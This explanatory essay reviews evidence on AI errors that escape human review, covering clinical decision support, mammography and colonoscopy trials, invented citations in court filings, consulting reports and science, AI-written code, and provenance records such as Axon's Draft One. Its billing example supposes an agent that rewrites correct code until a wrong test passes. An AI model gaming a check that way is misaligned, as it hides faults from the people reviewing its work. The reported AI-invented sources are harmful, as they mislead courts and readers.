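One reason was that clinicians often didn't act on the warnings. During the first month, visits were only slightly less likely to end with an unresolved red alert when clinicians could see the warnings than when the system ran silently. Penda's reviewers judged the alerts generally good. Managers then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "peer champions" and told each clinician how they ranked in responding to red alerts. The benefit grew after that, so the result reflects the managers' efforts as well as the AI.

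The panel judged only the notes, and a warning that prompts a clinician to write down a symptom makes the notes look better even if the clinician had already considered it. Korom and colleagues also asked patients how they were. Among those whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8 percent said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model that AI Consult used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

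### What happened to the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the earlier study, then ran a randomized trial with patients' health as the main outcome (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinical officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not. Failures included deaths and unresolved symptoms.

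After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, even though the raw rate was slightly higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw officers with the tool and 24 saw officers without it. The confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit. NPR reports a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures and notes that it was not statistically significant, but does not mention the raw rates.

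The trial did find better clinical decisions in the written records. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they rated a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four cents per patient.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92 percent of the recommendations mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts judged only 28 percent of the officers' responses justified. Since so few recommendations were unsafe, most unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on sound advice.

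These officers gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. When an AI checks a person's work, someone still has to judge its warnings, so the problem of human review remains. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial had no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the tool.

Better decisions may still have helped patients, but too little for the trial to detect. Few treatments fail in primary care, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which may have left less room for improvement than in other clinics. They also say that 14 days may be too short to see all the effects.

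### Mammograms with AI support

Undetected errors are easier to count in breast screening because some missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call these *interval cancers*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this method or reading with AI. In the AI group, software assessed the risk in each scan, and only high-risk scans went to two radiologists. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings.

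Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Sánchez reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI.

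Most of that improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer appearing between screenings. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. MASAI measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many women benefited from the extra detections.

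In MASAI, the software decided how many people would look at a scan and its assessment influenced the reading, so the trial isn't a clean test of AI as a checker. The ScreenTrustCAD study separated the roles more clearly. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If both cleared a scan, the AI could still send it to a joint discussion. This also worked better than conventional reading.

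### Does the order of work explain the difference?

Radiologists do much worse when researchers select or invent the AI's mistakes. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. In another experiment, ten British readers working unaided found a median of 71 percent of a set of cancers that an AI had failed to flag. When they used the AI, the median was only 39 percent.

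So AI support can improve the reading of mammograms overall and still cause serious harm whenever it is wrong. MASAI measured the combined effect, with errors at their natural rate, while these two experiments focused on the errors. Qazi's trial also focused on errors, but in diagnoses. If a wrong recommendation lowers a physician's score by 28 points, errors in half of the cases lower the average by 14 points, but errors in one case in twenty would lower it by only 1.4. The loss could be a little larger if physicians became less watchful as errors became rarer.

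The quality of the underlying model explains less of the contrast, because Qazi's trial and AI Consult both used GPT-4o. However, Qazi and colleagues deliberately made some of its advice worse.

The type of task probably matters too. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this. Screening also suits software because it is so repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

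Everett, Bunning and Chen, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of order on 70 clinicians while keeping the AI and the task the same. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in another the clinician did. The AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when the clinician went first and 75 percent with conventional resources alone. The clinician-first group did not do better than the AI-first group, which suggests that order is not the main reason checks by AI look safer. But nobody had planted errors in the AI's opinions, so the trial doesn't show which order protects better against bad advice.

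Other experiments show that how far people defer to an AI depends on when they see its advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI more when they saw its findings from the start. Those who made a provisional decision first rarely changed it when the AI disagreed. Sticking with a first decision protects people from wrong advice, but it also means they ignore advice that would have corrected their mistakes, as many of Penda's officers did.

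People can be swayed by an AI even after forming their own opinion. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence still moved strongly towards the AI's answer. But only five physicians diagnosed first, and the comparison group included three trainees, so experience could account for some of the difference between the groups.

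An AI that works second can also be influenced by what it reads. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models on published hospital cases and found that a clinician's stated reasoning could improve or worsen the models' advice. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes, so it may accept a plausible mistake in them, and it can't use a symptom that nobody recorded. Someone who examined the patient separately would provide a more independent check.

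Physicians may rely on AI less in ordinary practice than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that supported specialist consultations. Physicians who worked with the chatbot wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of colleagues who worked without it, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But they could still accept an occasional wrong suggestion without making their notes noticeably different overall.

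### Skill after months with AI

Physicians who work with AI every day might also become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks possible growths on the screen. In one randomized trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 55 percent of patients with the software and 40 percent without it.

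Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

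Sánchez treats this as an early warning because the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have changed at the same time. If the doctors tended to use the software for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for other factors and still found a decline, but they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

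The decline, if real, may reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may search the screen less actively when no marker appears. That habit could form within weeks and disappear as quickly, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain. Measuring the same doctors again after several months without the software would help distinguish the two.

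How much a decline matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. The software raised the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 percentage points in the randomized trial, and detection without it fell by 6.0 points in Poland. If both figures applied to the same clinic, the software would help doctors find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used it in more than about 30 percent of procedures. Patients whose doctors didn't use it would still be worse off than before.

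Penda's results suggest that an AI check might instead improve clinicians' skill. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which clinicians' initial work triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. The clinicians may have learned to make better decisions, or only to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Because AI Consult can run silently, Penda could find out which by hiding the alerts from experienced users, counting how many their work would have triggered, and asking physicians to examine some of the same patients independently.

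## Errors found in published and filed work

Outside experiments, an error that gets past review becomes known only if someone later finds it, such as an opposing lawyer, an auditor or a journalist. Such people have found invented sources in court filings, consulting reports, government policies and scientific papers, and automatic tools have found faults in published code. These cases are better evidence of which kinds of error get past review than of how often errors do.

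### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI invented. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of these cases involve people representing themselves.

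Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. In the 50 latest decisions in a copy from May 2026, the person at fault was representing themselves in 28 and was a lawyer in 18. All but eight entries list at least one source that did not exist, and most of those eight list only misquoted or misdescribed cases. For 42 of the 50, the database lists the AI tool as "implied", so the link to AI is an inference.

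Some of the errors came from people whose job includes catching other people's errors. Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case for which the database lists invented citations by both the prosecutor and the judge. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

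The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better AI models and tools. But it is too early to be sure of the decline, because decisions can take months to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now holds about 944 cases from before 2026, a third more than it did then. Late additions of 23 percent would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first.

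### A corrected motion that was still wrong

Some errors remain even after an opponent has pointed them out. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes a lawsuit against Nevada brothels by lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group. Their local lawyer used AI on a motion asking the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One defendant replied with a detailed account of the errors, including nonexistent sources and quotations that were not in the cited cases.

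Six NCOSE lawyers were working on the case and had a chance to review the plaintiff's next brief, which also contained misquotations. The brief mentioned the dispute over citations, but one of the lawyers told the judge that they had not read the defendant's objections. About a month after the defendant complained again, the plaintiff's side filed corrected versions. The corrected motion still cited one case that did not exist and another that did not address the point at issue.

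Both citations supported a central argument that Nevada law treats a contract made under threat as void. The plaintiff's new local lawyer later conceded that he could find no existing Nevada law to support it. Fixing the motion properly would therefore have meant dropping the argument or admitting that no authority supported it. The judge struck out the filings and made NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm pay the defendant's legal fees.

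*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incomplete correction in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The day after the defendants complained, the lawyer filed a new version that no longer had quotation marks around the invented quotations but still described the cases falsely. A reader can catch an invented quotation by searching the text of the decision, but has to read and understand the decision to see that a description is wrong.

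### Consulting reports and government documents

In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the welfare system. A university researcher had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

In October 2025 KPMG published a report on AI agents in business that made false claims about how UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the company GPTZero found the errors, the Financial Times verified them, and all four organisations disputed the claims. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says KPMG took the report down and began an investigation. The report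 had been public for about eight months when the errors became news in June 2026.

GPTZero also found that only 5 of the 45 references were accurate, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. City AM calls the other 40 titles fake, but The Decoder describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases, so some may be garbled references to real works. GPTZero sells AI-text detection software and benefits from such findings. The organisations' denials are stronger evidence, but they are about the case studies, not the references.

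A client could have found the bad references by looking them up. To check the case studies, the client would have had to ask UBS or the railway what they had done. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that people and AI systems treat claims from large consulting firms as credible and therefore reuse them. If a later article repeats a claim from the KPMG report, someone who checks the article against the report will find a match and might not check any further.

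In May 2026, EY withdrew a report on loyalty programmes that appeared to contain fake footnotes. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) lists four PwC reports in which GPTZero found invented citations, although the OECD's summary is AI-generated.

Governments have also published documents that cite invented sources. South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after problems were found in at least 6 of its 67 academic citations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, point to a prominent US report on children's health as another example.

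### Invented references in science

Invented references in scientific papers are easier to count, because researchers can check whole archives against databases of published work. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The researchers' software compared each reference with the official record for its PubMed identifier, a number that a US government index assigns to biomedical papers. An AI model screened out mismatches that were only formatting differences, and the researchers searched four databases for the remaining references. They flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as invented. Human reviewers checked a sample and estimated that 91 percent of the flagged references were in fact invented.

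Three other counts cover different publications. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked papers from three language technology conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports on NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe an analysis of work from five large publishers, done for the journal *Nature*.

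| Source | Publications | Number checked | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2023 | 2.47 million in all years | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | as above | 0.22% (1 in 458) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | as above | 0.36% (1 in 277) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language conferences, 2024 | 7,236 | about 0.3% |
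| Sakai and colleagues | Language conferences, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.6% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS, 2025 | 5,290 | at least 1.0% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | about 4,000 | at least 1.6% |

The *Nature* figure is a minimum because journalists manually checked only the 100 publications that software had rated most suspicious. They confirmed invalid references in 65. In another 22, the flagged references were to real works, and the journalists could not settle the remaining 13.

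Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references to known titles. Some references had always gone unmatched because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, but their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers counted only the later increase as hallucination. By August 2025 it amounted to 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, the archive Topaz and colleagues also used, and 1.91 percent in SSRN, an archive of social science papers. The researchers estimate that the four archives they studied gained at least 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

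The two audits of PubMed Central found very different rates. At an average of 51 references per paper, Zhao's rate implies about 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers in the last quarter of that year. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper is less likely to have. Zhao's method may overcount, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would count as hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Zhao's baseline is meant to remove such false alarms, but this works only if they stayed as common after 2022 as before.

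Both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues also found that the problem was spread across many papers, each with a few bad references. So a reader who checks three references in such a paper and finds them sound has learned little about the rest.

Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated research, learned that a paper in a dental journal had cited him for an article he did not recognise. The title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the citation gave *Nature* as the journal and a link that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said that the team had used ChatGPT to help identify references and had independently verified them all, and that the bad citation had slipped in during drafting.

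### How invented references get past journals

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published versions and estimate that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. This is effectively the share that authors, editors and reviewers together missed between posting and publication.

It probably overstates how many invented references journals let through, because it leaves out rejected papers. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI did the checks for *Nature*, says its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Journals may therefore stop many bad papers but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

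The preprint server arXiv checks papers less strictly. Its moderators reject papers with hallucinated references more often than other papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of such references still get through. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to Tay. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives hallucinated references and leftover comments from the AI as examples. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale.

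Publishers respond differently to hallucinated references. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Johnston's journal does not allow resubmission. But Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the already published papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

### Faults in AI-written code

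Liu and colleagues looked for faults in 302,579 commits (saved changes to a program) from 6,299 popular software projects. They chose commits with an explicit trace of an AI tool, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting an AI as co-author. They used programs that detect known problem patterns to scan the code before and after each commit. They counted a problem as introduced by AI if it appeared only in the later version, on a line that the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still in the project's latest version.

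About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems that the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7 percent) remained in the code, though another version of the paper gives 24.2 percent. Most of the problems introduced were minor, and 89.3 percent were "code smells", features such as unused variables that make a program harder to maintain. The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed.

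Some of the correctness problems were serious. In Firecrawl, a popular program for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed the fault 42 days later.

The survival rate differs from the share of problems that people missed, because a team may know about an unused variable and leave it, and a problem counts as gone if someone deletes the whole file for another reason. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 14 percent of the reported problems were not real. The scanners also can't detect most silent defects. For example, a billing function that ignores refunds would pass because it is valid, tidy code. The study mostly measures problems that free software could have flagged before anyone approved the change.

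There is less evidence on how people review such changes. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects accepted most changes proposed by the coding agent Claude Code, though many needed human revisions. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which developers kept only 52 percent of AI suggestions after review. These reviewers did not approve everything, but neither result shows how long they spent reviewing or how many faults they missed.

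### Error rates in human work

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample might contain AI code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) does make this comparison. Developers reversed 1.1 percent of commits by Claude Code, 32 percent below the rate for human commits, which implies a human rate of about 1.6 percent. They reversed commits by another agent, OpenHands, at a rate 34 percent above the human one.

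The study also examined who had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If an agent makes 10 percent of a project's commits and bugs are equally likely to follow anyone's work, the agent should have made the last change before about 10 percent of the fixes. Claude Code's actual share was one third of the expected share. The share was 38 percent of the expected level for OpenHands and 56 percent for another agent, Aider.

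These results count against the idea that AI code is generally buggier, but they depend on someone noticing the bug. If people read AI code less closely, they will find fewer of its faults and reverse fewer of its commits. The second measure also counts only fixes made by people. Someone who has an agent write a function may well have an agent repair it, and that repair would not be counted. Agents may also get simpler work, which would leave less room for bugs.

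The 2023 rate of invented references from Topaz and colleagues can serve as a rough upper limit on how often people invented references without AI, because ChatGPT was already available and probably produced some of that year's invented references. Even if people had invented all of them, that rate would explain only about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026. The rest could still have causes other than careless use of AI, because the audit could not distinguish carelessness from deliberate fraud or from "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research. However, Zhao and colleagues find more hallucinated references in papers whose wording suggests heavier use of AI.

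In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) suppose that people rarely invent a whole reference. But long before AI, authors commonly misspelled names, gave the wrong year and credited papers with claims the papers did not make. An audit that looks only for non-existent titles therefore compares people and AI on an error that people seldom make.

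### Why these counts are hard to interpret

Errors that are easy to find are over-represented in all of these records. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs that cite an invented case and 100 that misdescribe a real one, and opponents notice 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. A database of the noticed errors would contain nine times as many invented cases as misdescribed ones, even though both errors were equally common. Zhao and colleagues call citations one of the easiest places to detect hallucination. They think that citing real sources for claims they do not support is both more common and harder to find.

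Court counts also can't show the error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. From the first to the third quarter of 2026, the number of cases in Charlotin's database fell by 19 percent. If the number of filings prepared with AI grew by 20 percent over the same period, the rate per filing fell by about a third. Some of the rise in 2025 would have happened even with a constant error rate, because more people were using AI. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

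Even the scientific audits, which do have denominators, can't give a miss rate for people who use AI, because the number of references that came from AI is unknown. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented nearly 20 percent of the references in literature reviews it wrote. If authors took one reference in 20 from such a model, 1 percent of the references in their drafts would be invented. A published rate of 0.27 percent would then mean that 27 percent of the invented references had got past authors and journals. If authors took only one reference in 50 from the model, the same published rate would mean that about 68 percent had.

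Counts of errors also rise when people check more carefully. Johnston began checking references in ways she had not before 2025, so her journal's rejections would have risen even if authors had submitted no more fake references than before. Some counts include errors that may not involve AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that one tracker of AI failures lists a Nebraska case whose invented citations are of unknown origin.

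## Tracing an error to the person or the AI

Someone who blames the AI for a faulty bill or a false citation may mean that the AI made the mistake, that no reviewer could have been expected to notice it, or that it would not have happened without the AI. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true while the others are false.

### Three questions about one bill

Tracing an error can mean asking who introduced it (*origin*), who could have caught it before it did harm and with what evidence (*detection*), or whether it would have occurred without AI (*counterfactual*).

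In the original billing example, the agent made the error, because the instructions say to subtract refunds and it left them out. The programmer could have caught this by entering a $60 charge and a $60 refund. It is reasonable to expect the programmer to catch it, since most of the programmers who encountered this fault in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed it. Whoever wrote the supplied test could also have included a refund. It is unclear whether a programmer working without the agent would have avoided the error, since people forget refunds too.

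The answers change if the history behind the same wrong bill is different.

| What happened | Who introduced the error | Who could have caught it | Without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored a clear instruction | The agent | The programmer, by testing a refund | Unknown |
| The instruction didn't mention refunds | The programmer, and arguably the agent | Someone who knew the billing rules | Depends on who would have done the work |
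| The supplied test expected the wrong total | The author of the test | Anyone who compared the test with the rules | Quite likely |
| The programmer's edit broke a correct draft | The programmer | Someone who checked the edited version | Possibly not |

When the instruction is incomplete, the code matches what the programmer asked for, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. Finding it requires checking the code against the billing rules, which the programmer may never have seen. A colleague given the same instruction might have asked about refunds, but a programmer working alone from the same mistaken idea would probably have written the same function.

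A wrong test can make the agent seem responsible for somebody else's error. Suppose the agent first writes correct code, which returns 0 for the $60 charge and $60 refund. The test expects 60, so the agent changes the code until the test passes. The agent wrote every faulty line, but it did so to satisfy a test that somebody else got wrong. It could still have reported that the test contradicted the instructions. A human programmer who had to pass the same test might have noticed the contradiction, or might have changed the code as the agent did.

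The error in the last case might not have happened without the AI, even though the AI didn't introduce it. A programmer who had worked out the refund rule by hand would be less likely to delete it by accident while tidying the code.

### Records that can answer them

An investigator traces an error by finding the earliest version of the work that contains it. This requires the instructions, the AI's first draft and the later versions. If the instructions mention refunds and the first draft leaves them out, the AI introduced the error. If the first draft subtracts refunds and the final version doesn't, the edit history should show who or what made the change.

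Software teams already keep much of this history in their commits. But a label naming an AI as co-author, one of the traces that Liu and colleagues searched for, covers the whole commit. If a programmer tidies the agent's function before first committing it, the label doesn't show who wrote which part. Committing the agent's draft before anyone edits it would keep their work separate. A missing label is also weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

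Provenance records are less common for ordinary writing, though researchers have built tools that keep them. One is HaLLMark, which stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions as the writer works.

A review log is useful for tracing a failure to detect an error. It records what the reviewer had on screen, which tests they ran, what those tests returned and what they changed. If the log shows that the programmer entered the two $60 amounts and got 60 back, they had evidence of the fault in front of them. A programmer who opened a 300-line change for ten seconds can't have read it all, but a long viewing time is much weaker evidence that they did. The log also won't show whether the programmer had ever been told the refund rule.

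No record of an error can show whether it would have happened without AI, because the version made without AI never existed. A randomised comparison can show how many errors would have happened without AI across a group of similar tasks. Suppose a business randomly assigns 200 billing functions to programmers with an agent and 200 to programmers without one, and finds 12 faulty functions in the first group and 8 in the second. Leaving chance aside, about 8 functions in the first group would have been faulty if written without the agent, so at least 4 of the 12 faults would not have occurred without it.

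The agent could have caused as many as 12 faults, if it prevented all 8 that the programmers would have made alone and led to 12 different ones. Even if the two groups had equal totals, the agent could have prevented some faults and caused others. The comparison also can't identify which of the 12 faults the agent caused, so for any one wrong bill it gives at best a probability that the agent was responsible. In a real experiment of this size, a difference of 12 to 8 could easily be due to chance. The earlier method of dividing a change in escaped errors between the AI and its reviewers also applies only to totals, so it can't assign a particular error to either.

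### Where line-by-line authorship fails

A provenance record usually assigns each line or word to an author. This works for a price that someone mistyped, but an omission has no line to assign. The faulty billing function has a line that correctly adds up approved charges, but knowing that the agent wrote it doesn't explain why there is no line for refunds. To find out, someone has to trace the refund requirement through the billing rules, the instructions, the agent's plan and the first draft to see where it is first missing.

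Rewriting can also mean that the mistake was not made by whoever wrote the words. When an AI tidies an employee's muddled paragraph about cancelled charges, the AI writes every word of the result, but the misunderstanding is still the employee's. If an AI invents a regulation and the employee describes it in their own words, someone checking a record of who wrote each word would blame the employee, unless the record also included the AI's original suggestion.

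AI-text detectors have the same weakness. Even a perfect detector would identify only who chose the words. Detectors also have almost nothing to analyse in a false case citation, which consists of names and numbers in a fixed format. People can't replace the software, since they generally do little better than chance at recognising AI-generated text.

The kind of error is some evidence of whether a person or an AI made it, particularly when a source is invented, because people rarely make up a whole source. Suppose, with made-up figures, that lawyers prepare 2,000 of 10,000 briefs with AI, and that one in 50 of those cites an invented case, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. That makes 40 such briefs from lawyers who used AI and 8 from lawyers who didn't. Someone who blamed AI every time would be right in 40 of 48 cases, which may be good enough for a rough count, but would wrongly accuse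 8 lawyers of using it.

Those 8 might include people who unknowingly copied a fake citation from an older brief or a page of search results, when it had been invented by an AI they never used. For ordinary mistakes, such as a function that ignores refunds, the look of the error is even less useful for tracing its source.

### Memory for who wrote what

If nobody kept a record, an investigator can ask the people involved. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remember the AI's part in their own work. In the study, 184 adults in the US and Britain each produced 40 short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, in every combination. When they used it, they had to paste in its text instead of typing their own.

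About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and did the same for the wording. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers about the idea.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% |
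| Own | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |

When people had written a sentence themselves about an idea from the chatbot, they claimed about 62 percent of those ideas as their own, a higher error rate than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Who wrote the sentence seems to have affected their memory of whose idea it was. People credited AI with 36 percent of their own ideas if they had written the sentence with AI, compared with about 8 percent if they had written it alone.

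The high score for work done without AI is therefore weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because someone who remembered nothing and always answered "on my own" would have scored 100 percent on that work. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. They claimed to remember 39 percent of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, although the researchers had deliberately made those sentences distinctive.

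These were three-word ideas that the participants had no reason to remember. A programmer who spent an afternoon arguing with an agent about refunds would probably recall whose idea it was to leave them out. But Zindulka and colleagues point out that courts may ask lawyers, months after they filed a document, which parts of it an AI wrote. The study's participants had waited less than a week. A person can answer honestly and confidently and still be wrong.

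### Police reports written with Draft One

For some police reports, an officer's memory was the only record of which parts the officer had written and which parts the AI had. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn an officer's body camera audio into a draft report. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that they have reviewed the text, and copies the report into the police department's system.

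In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on the company's manuals and on public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither the AI's first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If the final report contained a false statement or biased language, no record showed whether it came from the AI or the officer. EFF gives the example of a report in which a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Draft One processes only audio, so either the officer added the gesture or the AI inferred it from what people said.

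Axon kept audit logs, but they showed only that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting. Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Axon itself tracked which reports used the product, and it exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

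An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) adds that keeping the text only in the browser prevents reports from being stored outside the department's records system.

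EFF answers the word-processor comparison by arguing that an officer who types a report is its only author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of two parties. This is convincing on the question of origin, because a court doesn't need an officer's discarded versions to know who wrote the final one. Concern about stray copies is a better reason to control where drafts are kept than to delete them all.

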